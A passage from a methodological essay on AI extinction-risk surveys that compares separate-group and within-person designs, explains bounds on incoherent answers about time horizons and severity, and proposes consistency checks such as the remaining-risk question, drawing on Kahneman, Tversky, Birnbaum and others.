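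By similar reasoning, the share of people who are sensitive, meaning they would give the broader event a higher probability, is at least the largest value of F_N(x) − F_B(x). The table applies all three bounds to the examples. In its last row, the lists for F to J are swapped.

| Answers about the narrower event | Answers about the broader event | Fewest reversed | Most reversed | Fewest sensitive |
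|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 5, 20, 40 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2, 4, 5, 20, 40 | 0, 1, 5, 6, 8 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A clear difference between groups in the right direction proves that some people are sensitive, but the others may still be incoherent. In the middle row, the mean rises from 4% to 14.2% and the answers to the broader question are higher at almost every position, yet three of the five people could still give a lower answer to the broader question. For instance, the people who answered 5%, 6% and 8% about 2050 might answer 2%, 4% and 5% about 2100.

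These results are much older than AI risk surveys. Economists call the condition for universal coherence first-order stochastic dominance. It is a special case of a theorem in Volker Strassen's *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965). G. D. Makarov (1981) found the best possible bounds on the distribution of a sum of two quantities when only their separate distributions are known, and the bounds for a difference follow by changing a sign. Yanqin Fan and Sang Soo Park (2010) applied such bounds to randomised experiments in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*. A medical trial has the same gap in its data because each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so it can show that the drug helps on average without showing how many patients it harms.

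### What identical distributions mean

As a corollary, if the two distributions are identical and everyone is coherent, then everyone is flat (B = N). Identical distributions have equal means, so the average of B − N is zero. Coherence rules out negative values of B − N, so the average can be zero only if every value is zero.

If everyone is coherent, even one person who gives a higher probability for the later date would raise the mean for that date. So if the two distributions really are identical, either everyone would give the same probability for both dates, or some people would give a lower probability for the later date, cancelling out the rises. This rules out the explanation that some people took the date into account and others ignored it, but nobody made a mistake.

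In the AI Impacts survey, the two groups had equal medians but different distributions. With the 100-year limit, 41% of researchers answered 10% or more, compared with 47% without it. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, at least 6% of researchers would have answered below 10% with the limit and 10% or more without it.

But a larger share of researchers gave at least 10% on the survey's narrower question, about loss of control (51%), than on its question about AI advances in general (47%). Taken at face value, those shares imply that at least 4% of researchers, if asked both questions, would have given at least 10% on the narrower one and less than 10% on the broader one. With groups of this size, though, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −1 to 9 points, so these shares alone don't establish that anyone would have done so.

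### What the bounds assume

The bounds depend on random assignment, no sampling error, and each person having one fixed answer to each question. Every survey departs from these assumptions to some degree.

Random assignment lets one group's answers stand in for what the other group would have said, but this can fail if people drop out after the survey has begun. Birnbaum warns in *Designing online experiments* that dropout is common online, where people can leave without telling an experimenter, and that it can make a comparison misleading even when the same proportion leaves each group. In his example, a workshop for an entrance exam includes a practice test. The workshop might lower people's scores but appear to raise them, if those who do badly on the practice test decide not to sit the exam.

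Dropout could have a similar effect. Sceptical people might find a question about extinction within ten years absurd and close the page, but answer one about the next century. The remaining answers for ten years would then be too high. AI Impacts had little trouble of this kind in 2023, when 95% of the people who answered any question reached the final page and, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

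Each group is only a sample of the people who might have answered. With small groups, the medians could match even if every person was sensitive, since chance might put more of the optimists in the group with the later date. Chance also inflates the minimum share of reversals, because that figure comes from the largest gap between two jagged curves. If the answers from two groups of 100 people came from the same smooth distribution, F_B would still exceed F_N by more than eight percentage points somewhere about half the time, so a gap of that size would not show that anyone was incoherent.

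The assumption of fixed answers is the hardest to defend. Mellers and colleagues describe a study by Skånér, Strender and Bring (1998), in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for a repeated case differed by at most 10 percentage points 62% of the time, by 11 to 20 points 25% of the time, and by more than 20 points 13% of the time. If doctors vary this much on identical cases in their own field, people guessing about human extinction may vary at least as much.

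A reversal means something different if a person's answers vary from one occasion to the next. A person might answer 5% when asked about 2050, 3% when asked about 2100 on another occasion, and 5% when asked about 2100 on a third. Under the bounds, the first two answers would count as a reversal, even though the person never held both at once. The group data can show that some people's separate answers would conflict, but we would need further evidence to show that those people would stand by both answers after seeing them together.

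### Can separate groups show that 9 is larger than 221?

Two groups may also understand the answer scale differently. Birnbaum demonstrated this in 1999 by asking one group to rate how large the number 9 is on a ten-point scale and another group to rate 221. The mean rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. The difference was statistically significant, so the usual rules for comparing groups would wrongly imply that people think 9 is larger than 221.

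No participant said so. Birnbaum's explanation is that nobody can judge a number as large or small without comparing it with something, and each group had to supply its own comparison. People who see 9 think of small numbers, and 9 is fairly large among those. People who see 221 think of numbers in the hundreds or thousands, most of which are larger. The groups therefore differed in both the number they judged and what they compared it with, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

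He argues that the same problem has misled researchers on more serious subjects. Experiments with separate groups suggested that people neglect base rates (how common something is in general) when they judge a particular case. When each person saw several base rates, they took them into account.

A person who rates the size of 9 as a 5 and the size of 221 as a 3 has broken no rule, because "large" can mean large for a one-digit number or large for a three-digit one. A probability of 5%, however, means one chance in twenty whether the deadline is 2050 or 2100. A person who gives 5% for 2050 and 3% for 2100 therefore breaks the extension rule, and can't defend the answers by saying that 3% is low for a long period.

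But people may not use percentages as the definition requires. Someone might feel that extinction is unlikely but worrying, then pick a number that seems to express that feeling. The number could depend on what else the question brings to mind. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which people took a "good chance" of cancer to mean a higher probability than a "good chance" of rain. Similarly, people asked about the next ten years might think of elections and recessions, while people asked about the next 500 might think of asteroids and the fall of civilisations. If AI extinction seems equally remote compared with either set of events, the two groups may give the same percentage.

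A follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides direct evidence that comparisons can change stated probabilities of extinction. AI Impacts describes how the researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than usual. Because the researchers changed the format and the comparisons together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. AI Impacts also points out that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%.

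Birnbaum's experiment is therefore a reason to doubt flat results from separate groups, but it does not prove that they are artefacts. The doubt is greatest for surveys that use verbal labels. A respondent who calls extinction "moderately likely" is in a similar position to someone rating the number 9, because the label has no fixed value and each group can interpret it to suit the period in the question. The doubt is smaller for surveys that ask for percentages, and would be smaller still if both groups saw the same list of reference risks before answering.

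Kahneman has defended using separate groups by arguing that ordinary life is more like a between-group experiment, because people usually see one version of a question at a time. Birnbaum replies that anyone who accepts this should also accept that 9 is larger than 221. Each has a point, but about a different use of the data. An AI researcher whom a journalist asks for the probability of extinction within thirty years will not normally consider fifty years as well. If answers given this way ignore the horizon, readers should know that, regardless of what the same researcher would say when comparing the two periods. But a between-group experiment can't show that the researcher is incoherent.

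### From 5% in 100 years to 5% for all time

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, assumes individual coherence in replying to critics who noticed that only about a quarter of respondents received the extinction question with the 100-year limit. She says that the other respondents received similar questions and that all the groups' answers support one conclusion. Since removing a deadline can't make a risk smaller, she infers that the median researcher in the whole sample sees an overall risk of at least 5%.

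Because the researchers were assigned to groups at random, if at least half of the 100-year group answered 5% or more, then about half or more of all the researchers would have done so if asked the same question. To be coherent, each of those people must also give at least 5% with no time limit. So about half or more of all the researchers would give at least 5% with no limit, even though some of them never saw that question. In the notation used above, Grace assumes that N ≤ B for each person and deduces a minimum for the median of B from the median of N.

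The argument is valid, but its premise is about individuals, and comparing the survey's groups can't confirm it. The answers about loss of control give some reason to doubt it. Their median was 10%, so by the same reasoning the median for AI advances in general should be at least 10%, but it was 5%. The conflict may be small, because just over half of one group and just under half of the other gave at least 10%. But AI Impacts itself says that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when they are asked for in different ways.

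Grace's conclusion is safer than this conflict suggests, because it claims only a minimum of 5%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the broadest question had a median of 5%, so the conclusion needs no inference for them. It does need one for the researchers who answered a narrower question, but that inference can hold even if some of them are incoherent. Suppose that 60% of researchers would give at least 5% for the next 100 years, and that a tenth of all researchers would incoherently drop below 5% when asked about all time. At least half would still give 5% or more. If a fifth dropped below 5% instead, only 40% would be guaranteed to give 5% or more, and the median could be lower than 5%.

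## What does asking one person both questions reveal, and what does it change?

Katja Grace's inference depends on how researchers who give at least 5% for the next 100 years would answer a question about all time. AI Impacts could check this by asking everyone both questions. It could then count the researchers who gave the narrower event a higher probability, instead of calculating a minimum and a maximum.

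Asking everyone both questions also makes the average change easier to measure. People's estimates of extinction risk vary widely, so if two separate groups each answer one question, one group may contain more pessimists by chance. When each person answers both, a pessimist raises the average for both dates, and subtracting one average from the other removes most of that effect. If the answers to each question have a standard deviation of σ and a person's two answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated average change is 2σ²/n for two groups of n people each, but 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for n people who answer both questions. If σ is 20 percentage points and ρ is 0.8, 40 people who answer both questions give the same precision as 400 people split into two equal groups (a standard error of two points). Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, calls this an immense economy when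 participants are expensive to recruit, as AI experts are.

The saving is worth little, though, if seeing one question changes how people answer the other.

### What the second question changes

A person who is asked about extinction by 2050 and then by 2100 can see that the researcher is interested in dates. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, compare such hints to Socrates' method of leading a pupil to the right answer with a series of easy questions. They warn that when a study of intuition asks one person several versions of a question, it may create the effect it is meant to test. In one experiment they describe, people began to take account of base rates after seeing a series of problems that differed in little else. In another, people responded to base rates that were irrelevant to the answer, because nothing else distinguished the problems.

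The experiment with irrelevant base rates matters most for AI surveys. If people respond to whatever varies, a higher answer for 2100 may show only that they noticed the date had changed and assumed their answer should change too. A researcher could check this by also varying something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the question says "humanity" or "the human species". If the wording moved answers as much as fifty extra years did, the response to the date would be weak evidence that people had considered the extra time.

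When a survey asks about several time horizons, a respondent's own first answer can also act as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group for the probability that Turkey had more than 5 million people, and another for the probability that it had fewer than 65 million. When both groups then guessed the population, the first group's median guess was 17 million and the second's was 35 million. People could reasonably have taken the numbers in the questions as clues, but randomly generated numbers had a similar effect in other experiments.

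Kahneman (2018), in a Nobel lecture first given in 2002, describes a pattern that anchoring would explain. In one experiment, the same people said how much they would pay to restore several species whose populations had fallen by different percentages. Larger declines raised the offers slightly, and by about the same number of dollars whether the species was popular or not. One would expect a larger decline to add more to the offer for a popular species. Kahneman thinks people started from their feeling about the species and adjusted slightly for the size of the loss.

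Horizon answers could show the same pattern. On the constant-hazard benchmark, someone who gives 1% for 50 years should give about 2% for 100, and someone who gives 20% should give 36%. If both add two points, they have probably adjusted from an anchor without working out how much risk the extra years bring, although the person at 20% may believe that most of the danger comes early.

People may also adjust their answers to avoid looking foolish. A respondent who has entered 5% for the risk by 2050 can see that 3% by 2100 would be a mistake, and may enter 6% without thinking about the second half of the century. The answers would be coherent, but the extra percentage point would carry almost no information about what the respondent expects to happen after 2050.

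### Three grades of test

How strongly these pressures act depends on how easily people can see that one event includes the other. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a description of a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and took part in antinuclear demonstrations as a student. Participants judged the probability that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second description sounds more like Linda, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

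The table shows their three kinds of test, with an equivalent AI question for each.

| Test | What each person judged | Result | Equivalent question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | A list with either the combined description or its separate parts | Students ranked the combined description higher (average rank 3.3, against 4.4 for "bank teller") | One group estimates extinction by 2050, another by 2100 |
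| Direct but subtle | A list of eight statements that included both | 88% ranked the combined description higher, across Linda and a similar problem | Each person estimates both, at separate points in a long list of risks |
| Direct and transparent | The two statements alone | 85% of students chose the combined description | Each person sees both dates side by side, with a note that "by 2100" includes the years before 2050 |

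An indirect test shows whether unaided judgements follow the rule. A subtle test shows whether people compare the two events when given the chance, and a transparent test shows whether they follow the rule when the comparison is hard to avoid. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to do better when they saw both statements, and were surprised that the students' average ranks for Linda were the same in the subtle test as in the indirect one. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced probability courses, made the error about as often as everyone else.

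Statistical training helped only when the two statements were easy to compare. When people rated just those two on a nine-point scale, 82% of undergraduates gave the combined statement the higher rating, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Later interviews showed that most of the untrained students had noticed that one statement included the other. They didn't see why this should decide their ratings, and one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

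Kahneman and Tversky distinguish errors of application, in which people accept a rule but fail to use it, from errors of comprehension, in which they don't see that the rule is valid. Of the psychology graduate students they tested, 83% endorsed an argument for the correct answer about Linda, compared with 43% of untrained undergraduates. A reversal in an AI survey could be either kind of error. People who accept the rule would want to correct their answers on seeing them together, but those who don't might see nothing to correct.

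The error rates for Linda are a poor guide to how many people will rate an event as more likely by 2050 than by 2100. Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to produce errors, by adding a detail that made the narrower event a better story. Changing 2100 to 2050 adds no such detail. One of their problems suggests that people make far fewer errors with plain thresholds. They described a student whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds, and asked 96 undergraduates to rank several possible results of his next race by likelihood. Nobody ranked a time under 4:00 above a time under 4:06, but 76% ranked the combination of a fast second half and a mile under four minutes above one of its parts.

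Similarly, only about 7% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave milestone probabilities that fell over time. Their questions listed all three dates together, which made them close to a transparent test. We should expect more reversals if a question adds a cause or a story. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters, most of them professionals, for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The AI Impacts question about loss of control is more like the Polish invasion than the mile race, because it names a route to disaster. Asking the same researchers about loss of control and about AI advances in general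 would show whether they still give higher answers for loss of control when they see both questions.

Small changes in wording affect how often people make mistakes. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the narrower group. The rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It fell to 25% when they were asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. Researchers who report how many people gave incoherent answers about AI should therefore also report the layout and wording of the questions.

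### Which comparison is closer to ordinary judgement?

Psychologists have argued for decades about which design to trust. Kahneman prefers separate groups, partly because they resemble ordinary life. He objects especially to factorial experiments, in which each person sees every combination of the features being varied, because they make it obvious that each feature is supposed to matter. On this view, asking one person both questions measures how well people reason when given a hint about what should matter.

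Michael Birnbaum and Allen Parducci hold that, for subjective judgements, comparing separate groups is riskier than asking each person both questions, because each question can bring different comparisons to mind. In Parducci's theory, a rating depends on where an item falls among the other items a person has in mind. Asking both questions at least gives everyone the same items to compare.

The experiment in which separate groups rated 9 as larger than 221 supports this argument less than it once seemed to. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, found that the result depended on the answer scale, which ran from 1 to 10. Just over half of the people who rated the number 9 on that scale gave it a 9, apparently because they took the scale as the range of numbers to consider. On a slider without numbers, or on a scale from 1 to 1,000, people rated 221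 as larger.

But Leong and colleagues found two new examples in which the slider ruled out that explanation. Separate groups rated 9 as larger than 009, and −2 as larger than 2. The zeros in 009 suggest three-digit numbers, and −2 brings negative numbers to mind. So Birnbaum's general warning still holds, although his best-known example doesn't support it.

Greenwald argues that seeing only one version of a question is itself a context, so separate groups don't provide a neutral standard. The better design is the one whose context resembles the situation to which the researcher wants to apply the results. A newspaper poll with a single question about extinction resembles a between-group experiment. A government that compares several hazards over five, 20 and 50 years is closer to a within-person experiment, so a survey that shows experts all three periods would be a better guide to the advice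 it will get.

He also lists three ways in which earlier questions can distort later answers. The first is practice, where people change as they repeat a task, so someone who had never thought about extinction may have thought hard about it by the third question. The second is sensitization, where seeing the versions together draws attention to their differences. The third is carry-over, where the effect of an earlier version persists, as an anchor does. Researchers can separate the questions in time or vary other features to disguise the one they care about. They can also randomise the order, but this doesn't remove a distortion that is stronger in one order than the other. For example, seeing 500 years first may lower answers for 50 years by more than seeing 50 years first raises answers for 500. The average over both orders would then still be distorted.

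### Do people see through the design?

Much of the case against asking one person both questions rests on the belief that participants will guess what the researcher wants. To test this, Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, showed 72 psychology students both versions of three well-known problems that researchers had originally given to separate groups, and asked them to guess each hypothesis. Even with lenient marking, only 7% guessed correctly for a problem about child custody, 32% for one about a disease outbreak and 3% for one about lotteries. By comparison, 88% guessed the hypothesis of an experiment with an obvious purpose, which was included as a check. Specialists were poor judges of what students would notice, as 54% of the 46 surveyed expected the custody problem to be completely transparent.

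In a separate experiment, 89 students answered both versions of each problem in random order. Lambdin and Shaffer analysed all the answers, then only the first answer from each person, and reached the same conclusions both ways. They recommend asking everyone both versions by default.

The figures for the disease problem are less reassuring than that conclusion. Students chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble, with the results described as either lives saved or deaths. In their first answers, 76% of students chose the certain result when the question was about lives saved and 27% when it was about deaths, a gap of 49 points. Across all answers, the figures were 62% and 34%. Subtracting the first answers from the totals gives about 48% and 40% for second answers, a gap of eight points. The wording had much less effect on second answers, as one would expect if some students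 repeated their earlier choice.

So people can fail to guess a hypothesis and still be influenced by an earlier question. The test is also more obvious in horizon questions than in these three problems. Respondents can notice that the date has changed from 2050 to 2100, and realise that the probability shouldn't fall, without knowing the researcher's theory.

### Scope tests in valuation surveys

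Economists have faced the same design choice in contingent valuation, which surveys people about what they would pay for things without a market price, such as clean lakes. A scope test checks whether people offer more for a larger benefit. An external scope test compares answers from separate groups, and an internal one compares answers from the same person. The survey about birds drowning in oil ponds was an external test. In 1993, a panel advising the US government, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, listed inadequate response to scope among the faults that would make a contingent valuation survey unreliable.

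People usually pass internal tests, while results from external tests are more mixed. Kahneman describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee in which the two kinds of test gave opposite results. One group priced a set of 24 pieces of dinnerware, all in good condition. Another priced a set with the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, seven intact and nine broken. The average offers were $33 for the smaller set and $23 for the larger one. People who saw both sets consistently offered more for the larger. The broken pieces apparently made the whole set seem worse, and comparing the sets directly made it obvious that the buyer would lose nothing by taking them.

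The bird survey is also unusual among external tests. Richard Carson's 1997 review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, found that most comparisons between separate groups had detected some response to scope. But as Kahneman points out, the hypothesis that people completely neglect quantity is strictly true only if everyone ignores it, so a large enough study will reject it even if only a few people take quantity into account. Similarly, a statistically significant difference between AI risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 rules out total neglect of the date, but doesn't show that most people considered it.

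People can fail a scope test for sensible reasons. Thomas Heberlein and colleagues (2005), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, gave people in Wisconsin internal scope tests for several environmental goods and interviewed some of those who failed. Their answers often made sense given what they knew and cared about. For example, someone might be glad to have some wolves in the state but value a larger population less because it would cause more trouble.

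That defence covers flat answers but not a reversal in probability, which is incoherent whatever the person knows or cares about. An interviewer can ask a respondent who gives 5% for both 2050 and 2100 what they expect to happen between those years.

### Orderly answers at an arbitrary level

Nearly everyone could pass the within-person test, giving higher probabilities for later dates and lower ones for worse harms, and still have estimates that are badly wrong, or even largely arbitrary. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, 2003) showed how this can happen with prices.

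Researchers asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of several products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is effectively random. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the lowest fifth offered about $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. In another experiment, students first considered either 10 or 50 cents as payment for listening to an unpleasant noise, then said how much they would need. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, but the 50-cent group asked for more overall.

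The students' answers were consistent with one another, but an irrelevant number had shifted all of them. The size of this effect is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and found a weaker anchoring effect that was not statistically significant. Whatever the size of the effect, a test that only compares a person's answers with each other can't detect an error that all the answers share.

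One respondent might put AI risk at 2% over 50 years and 4% over 100 years, while another answers 20% and 36%. Both follow the constant-hazard benchmark almost exactly, but the second respondent's estimates are about ten times as high. A researcher can't tell from this pattern whether they weighed evidence to reach 2% and 20% or started from numbers they had seen earlier in the questionnaire. The researcher could test this by showing randomly chosen respondents different irrelevant numbers beforehand and measuring how far the whole set of answers moves.

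### Getting both comparisons from one survey

The same doubt about second answers arose over the 2018 survey of Americans, which asked everyone about extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. When the results appeared online, a reader asked whether seeing all three horizons had led people to scale their answers so that they looked reasonable together. Another reader replied that the existing data could be used to check this. Because the questions came in random order, one could compare only each person's first answer, which the other two horizons could not have influenced.

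The reader who suggested this also expected the starting question to affect everything that followed. Suppose people's unaided answer is 5% whatever the horizon, and they then adjust it when they see a different one:

| Order of questions | Answer for 50 years | Answer for 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years first | 5% | 20% |
| 500 years first | 1% | 5% |
| **Average of all answers** | **3%** | **12.5%** |
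| **First answers only** | **5%** | **5%** |

Every person in this example is coherent and sensitive to the horizon, and the average of all answers rises fourfold, but the first answers do not vary with the horizon. Someone who saw only the overall averages would conclude that people consider time when they think about extinction, but these people do so only after seeing a second horizon.

The published medians from 2018 combine all the question orders, so checking whether this happened would require the underlying data. With 395 participants and three horizons, about 130 people answered each horizon first, which is enough to detect a difference as large as the eight points between the overall means for 50 and 100 years.

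Using only first answers reduces precision, because each horizon gets a fraction of the sample. A survey of 1,000 people with five horizons has 200 first answers for each. Within-person comparisons can still use everyone, so researchers should choose the sample size to suit the first-answer comparison.

The survey must also prevent later questions from influencing the first answer. The reader who raised the original doubt asked whether participants could go back and change earlier responses. Each question therefore needs its own page, with no back button, and the introduction shouldn't mention that other dates will follow. The survey has to record the order in which each person saw the questions. It should also keep the first answers of people who leave early, since someone who quits at the 500-year question has already given a valid answer about 50 years.

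## Which consistency checks can a questionnaire contain, and how are failures scored?

When one person answers several questions, a researcher can test the answers against rules besides the two for horizon and severity. The table lists six checks, each with an item about AI.

| Check | Rule | What the respondent estimates | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | P(s, T₁) ≤ P(s, T₂) if T₁ is earlier | Extinction from AI by 2050; by 2100 | 5%; 3% |
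| Higher severity | P(s₂, T) ≤ P(s₁, T) if s₂ is worse | At least one million deaths from AI by 2100; extinction from AI by 2100 | 4%; 6% |
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | AI causes extinction by 2100; AI does not cause extinction by 2100 | 10%; 80% |
| Exclusive categories | The probabilities add up to 100% | The worst harm from AI by 2100: under one million deaths; at least one million, but under 10% of humanity; at least 10%, but not extinction; extinction | 80%; 20%; 10%; 5% |
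| Product rule | P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe) | Catastrophe by 2100; extinction by 2100 if there is a catastrophe by then; extinction by 2100 | 10%; 20%; 6% |
| Remaining risk | P(T₂) = P(T₁) + [1 − P(T₁)] × r | Extinction by 2050; extinction by 2100 if it has not happened by 2050 (r); extinction by 2100 | 5%; 5%; 5% |

The horizon and severity checks are inequalities, so a flat answer always passes them. The other four checks are equations, which are easier to fail through rounding, but the last two can show whether a respondent meant to give a flat answer.

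The product rule can help show whether someone who gives the same probability for two severities did so deliberately. It says that the probability of extinction equals the probability of a catastrophe times the probability that the catastrophe ends in extinction, and it applies only if the definition of catastrophe includes extinction. Someone who gives 5% both for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity and for extinction therefore implies that any such catastrophe is certain to end in extinction. The researcher can ask for that probability directly. If the answer is close to 100%, it fits the "extinction or bliss" view of AI, and the flat answer was probably deliberate. An answer of 20% implies a 1% chance of extinction, which conflicts with the 5% already given.

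Exclusive categories test coherence only if the respondent can get the total wrong. If a form shows a running total and requires it to reach 100% before the respondent can continue, everyone's answers will be coherent. To use the categories as a check, a survey has to ask about each one on a separate page.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied the same checks to AI systems that make forecasts, so that they could test the forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. When asked about sports records in successive years, GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a record would get worse, which is impossible. They point out that a failed check proves at least one of the answers is wrong but doesn't show which.

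*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to ten rules. One that suits AI risk surveys compares a respondent's overall estimate with their estimates under different scenarios. If a respondent gives a 1% risk of catastrophe under slow AI progress and 5% under rapid progress, and slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, the overall risk must lie between 1% and 5%. An overall answer of 3% implies that the two scenarios are equally likely, and respondents can also be asked how likely they think each one is.

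In tests by Paleka and colleagues, AI models that did better on some checks, including ones about conditional probabilities, also made more accurate forecasts, with correlations above 0.9. Other checks predicted accuracy poorly. The forecasts covered events a few months ahead, so this is weak evidence about people estimating extinction risk, but it is a reason to include the product rule. The researchers could also ask a model each question separately, so that it had no earlier answers to refer to, whereas people taking a survey may remember theirs.

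### The remaining-risk check

A respondent who gives 5% for extinction from AI by both 2050 and 2100 implies that there is no risk between those dates. A survey can find out whether the respondent means this by asking about those years directly:

*Suppose that AI has not caused human extinction by the end of 2050. What is the probability that it will do so by the end of 2100?*

Call the answer r. Extinction by 2100 can happen in two ways: either it happens by 2050, or humanity survives until then and it happens later. The probability of the second is the chance of surviving until 2050 multiplied by r, so:

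P(by 2100) = P(by 2050) + [1 − P(by 2050)] × r

If the respondent answers 5%, the three answers conflict, because the risk by 2100 would then be 5% + 95% × 5% = 9.75%, and the respondent gave only 5%. If the respondent answers "about zero", they meant to give the same probability for both dates.

| Answer about the years after 2050 | Implied probability by 2100 | What it suggests about the flat answer |
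|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | The respondent meant it |
| 0.5% | 5.5% | The respondent sees a small extra risk, lost in rounding |
| 2% | 6.9% | Mild conflict |
| 5% | 9.75% | Clear conflict, unless the respondent rounds heavily |
| 20% | 24% | Severe conflict |

The check also works when answers rise with the time horizon. Someone who gives 5% for 2050 and 12% for 2100 implies a remaining risk of (12 − 5)/95, or about 7.4%. If the same person puts the remaining risk at 30%, their answer for 2100 should have been 33.5%. They raised their answer for the later date, but by much less than their 30% estimate requires.

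When the answers conflict, 9.75% may not be the respondent's real estimate, because someone who writes 5% whenever a question mentions AI and extinction would also write it in the follow-up, without considering the years after 2050. To test for this, researchers can give randomly chosen respondents a shorter period, such as 2050 to 2060. If they also answer 5%, the follow-up question has the same problem as the original ones, which is that answers don't change with the time period.

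Some respondents may have a clear view of the risk in each period but not know how to combine the two figures. Peters, Kunreuther and colleagues (2012), in *Protective Measures, Personal Experience, and the Affective Psychology of Time*, found that few of their participants could do the calculations needed to take time into account. Small arithmetic mistakes matter little here. Someone who adds 5% and 5% gets 10%, which is only a quarter of a percentage point too high. But someone who averages them gets 5%, which looks like a failure to notice the date.

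Strong feelings may also make people overlook time. Peters and colleagues asked people to imagine renting a flat for one or two years and deciding whether to buy a deadbolt. People were more likely to buy the lock for the longer lease if the belongings in the flat had no special meaning, but the length of the lease made little difference if the belongings were special to them, even when they were told to think harder. The experiments measured worry and willingness to buy, so they don't show that people ignore the time horizon when they estimate the probability of extinction, but they suggest that asking respondents to think carefully may not be enough to make them consider it.

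### The Consistency in Risk Perception task

Psychologists already have an established test that combines several of these checks. In 2007, the decision researchers Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a battery of tasks called Adult Decision-Making Competence. Their later review, *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020), defines such competence as the ability to follow the principles of rational choice. One of the tasks, Consistency in Risk Perception, asks for the probability of ten everyday events in the next year, and then for the same events in the next five years. As Bavolar (2013), in *Validation of the Adult Decision-Making Competence in Slovak students*, explains, the 20 answers form 20 pairs:

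| Type of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10 | A car accident in the next year; in the next five years |
| Nested events | 6 | Dying in a terrorist attack; dying from any cause |
| Complement | 4 | Having a car accident; driving without an accident |

The score is the percentage of pairs that follow the rules of probability. Each answer belongs to two pairs, so one misplaced mark can make both fail.

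In two of the ten horizon pairs, the longer period should have the lower probability, because people are less likely to avoid a car accident for five years than for one, and less likely to keep an address in the same state. A participant who raises every answer for the longer period will get these pairs wrong. An AI survey could include the same kind of check by asking for the probability that the world reaches 2050 without AI causing a million deaths, and the probability that it reaches 2100 without this happening.

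The original American sample averaged 70%, so adults broke a rule in an average of six pairs out of 20. Bavolar's 508 Slovak students averaged 79%. Both scores are less impressive given that random answers, on a scale with a mark every five points, would score a little over 40%, because about half of the horizon and nested pairs would be in the right order by luck.

Giving the same answer to both questions in a horizon or nested pair breaks no rule. If equal answers count as consistent, a participant who marks 10% for all 20 questions passes 16 pairs and scores 80%, which is above the average in both samples. Marking 50% throughout would score 100%. An AI risk survey that reported only this score would rate people who ignored every date and death toll as highly consistent, so it needs to count flat answers separately from those that change with the date or death toll.

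The task is moderately reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the parts of a test agree, was 0.72 in the original sample and 0.76 in Slovakia. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports an alpha of 0.65 among 214 Americans aged 30. A shorter version for young people had an alpha of only 0.45 to 0.50.

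Parker and colleagues also compared the scores of 146 people who took the youth battery at 19 and the adult one at 30. Scores on the whole battery correlated at 0.50 over the 11 years, but scores on Consistency in Risk Perception correlated at only 0.07, which was not statistically significant. Imprecise measurement explains only part of this, because the reliability figures suggest that a perfectly stable skill would still have produced a correlation of about 0.5. The two versions differ in their questions and length, so the result doesn't prove that the skill changes, but it is a reason not to treat a respondent's failures in one AI survey as evidence of a lasting trait.

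### Scoring a grid of answers

An AI risk survey that asks about three levels of harm over three horizons produces a grid of nine answers. Here is one respondent's:

| Harm from AI | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one million deaths | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Deaths of at least 10% of humanity | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Extinction | 3% | 6% | 6% |

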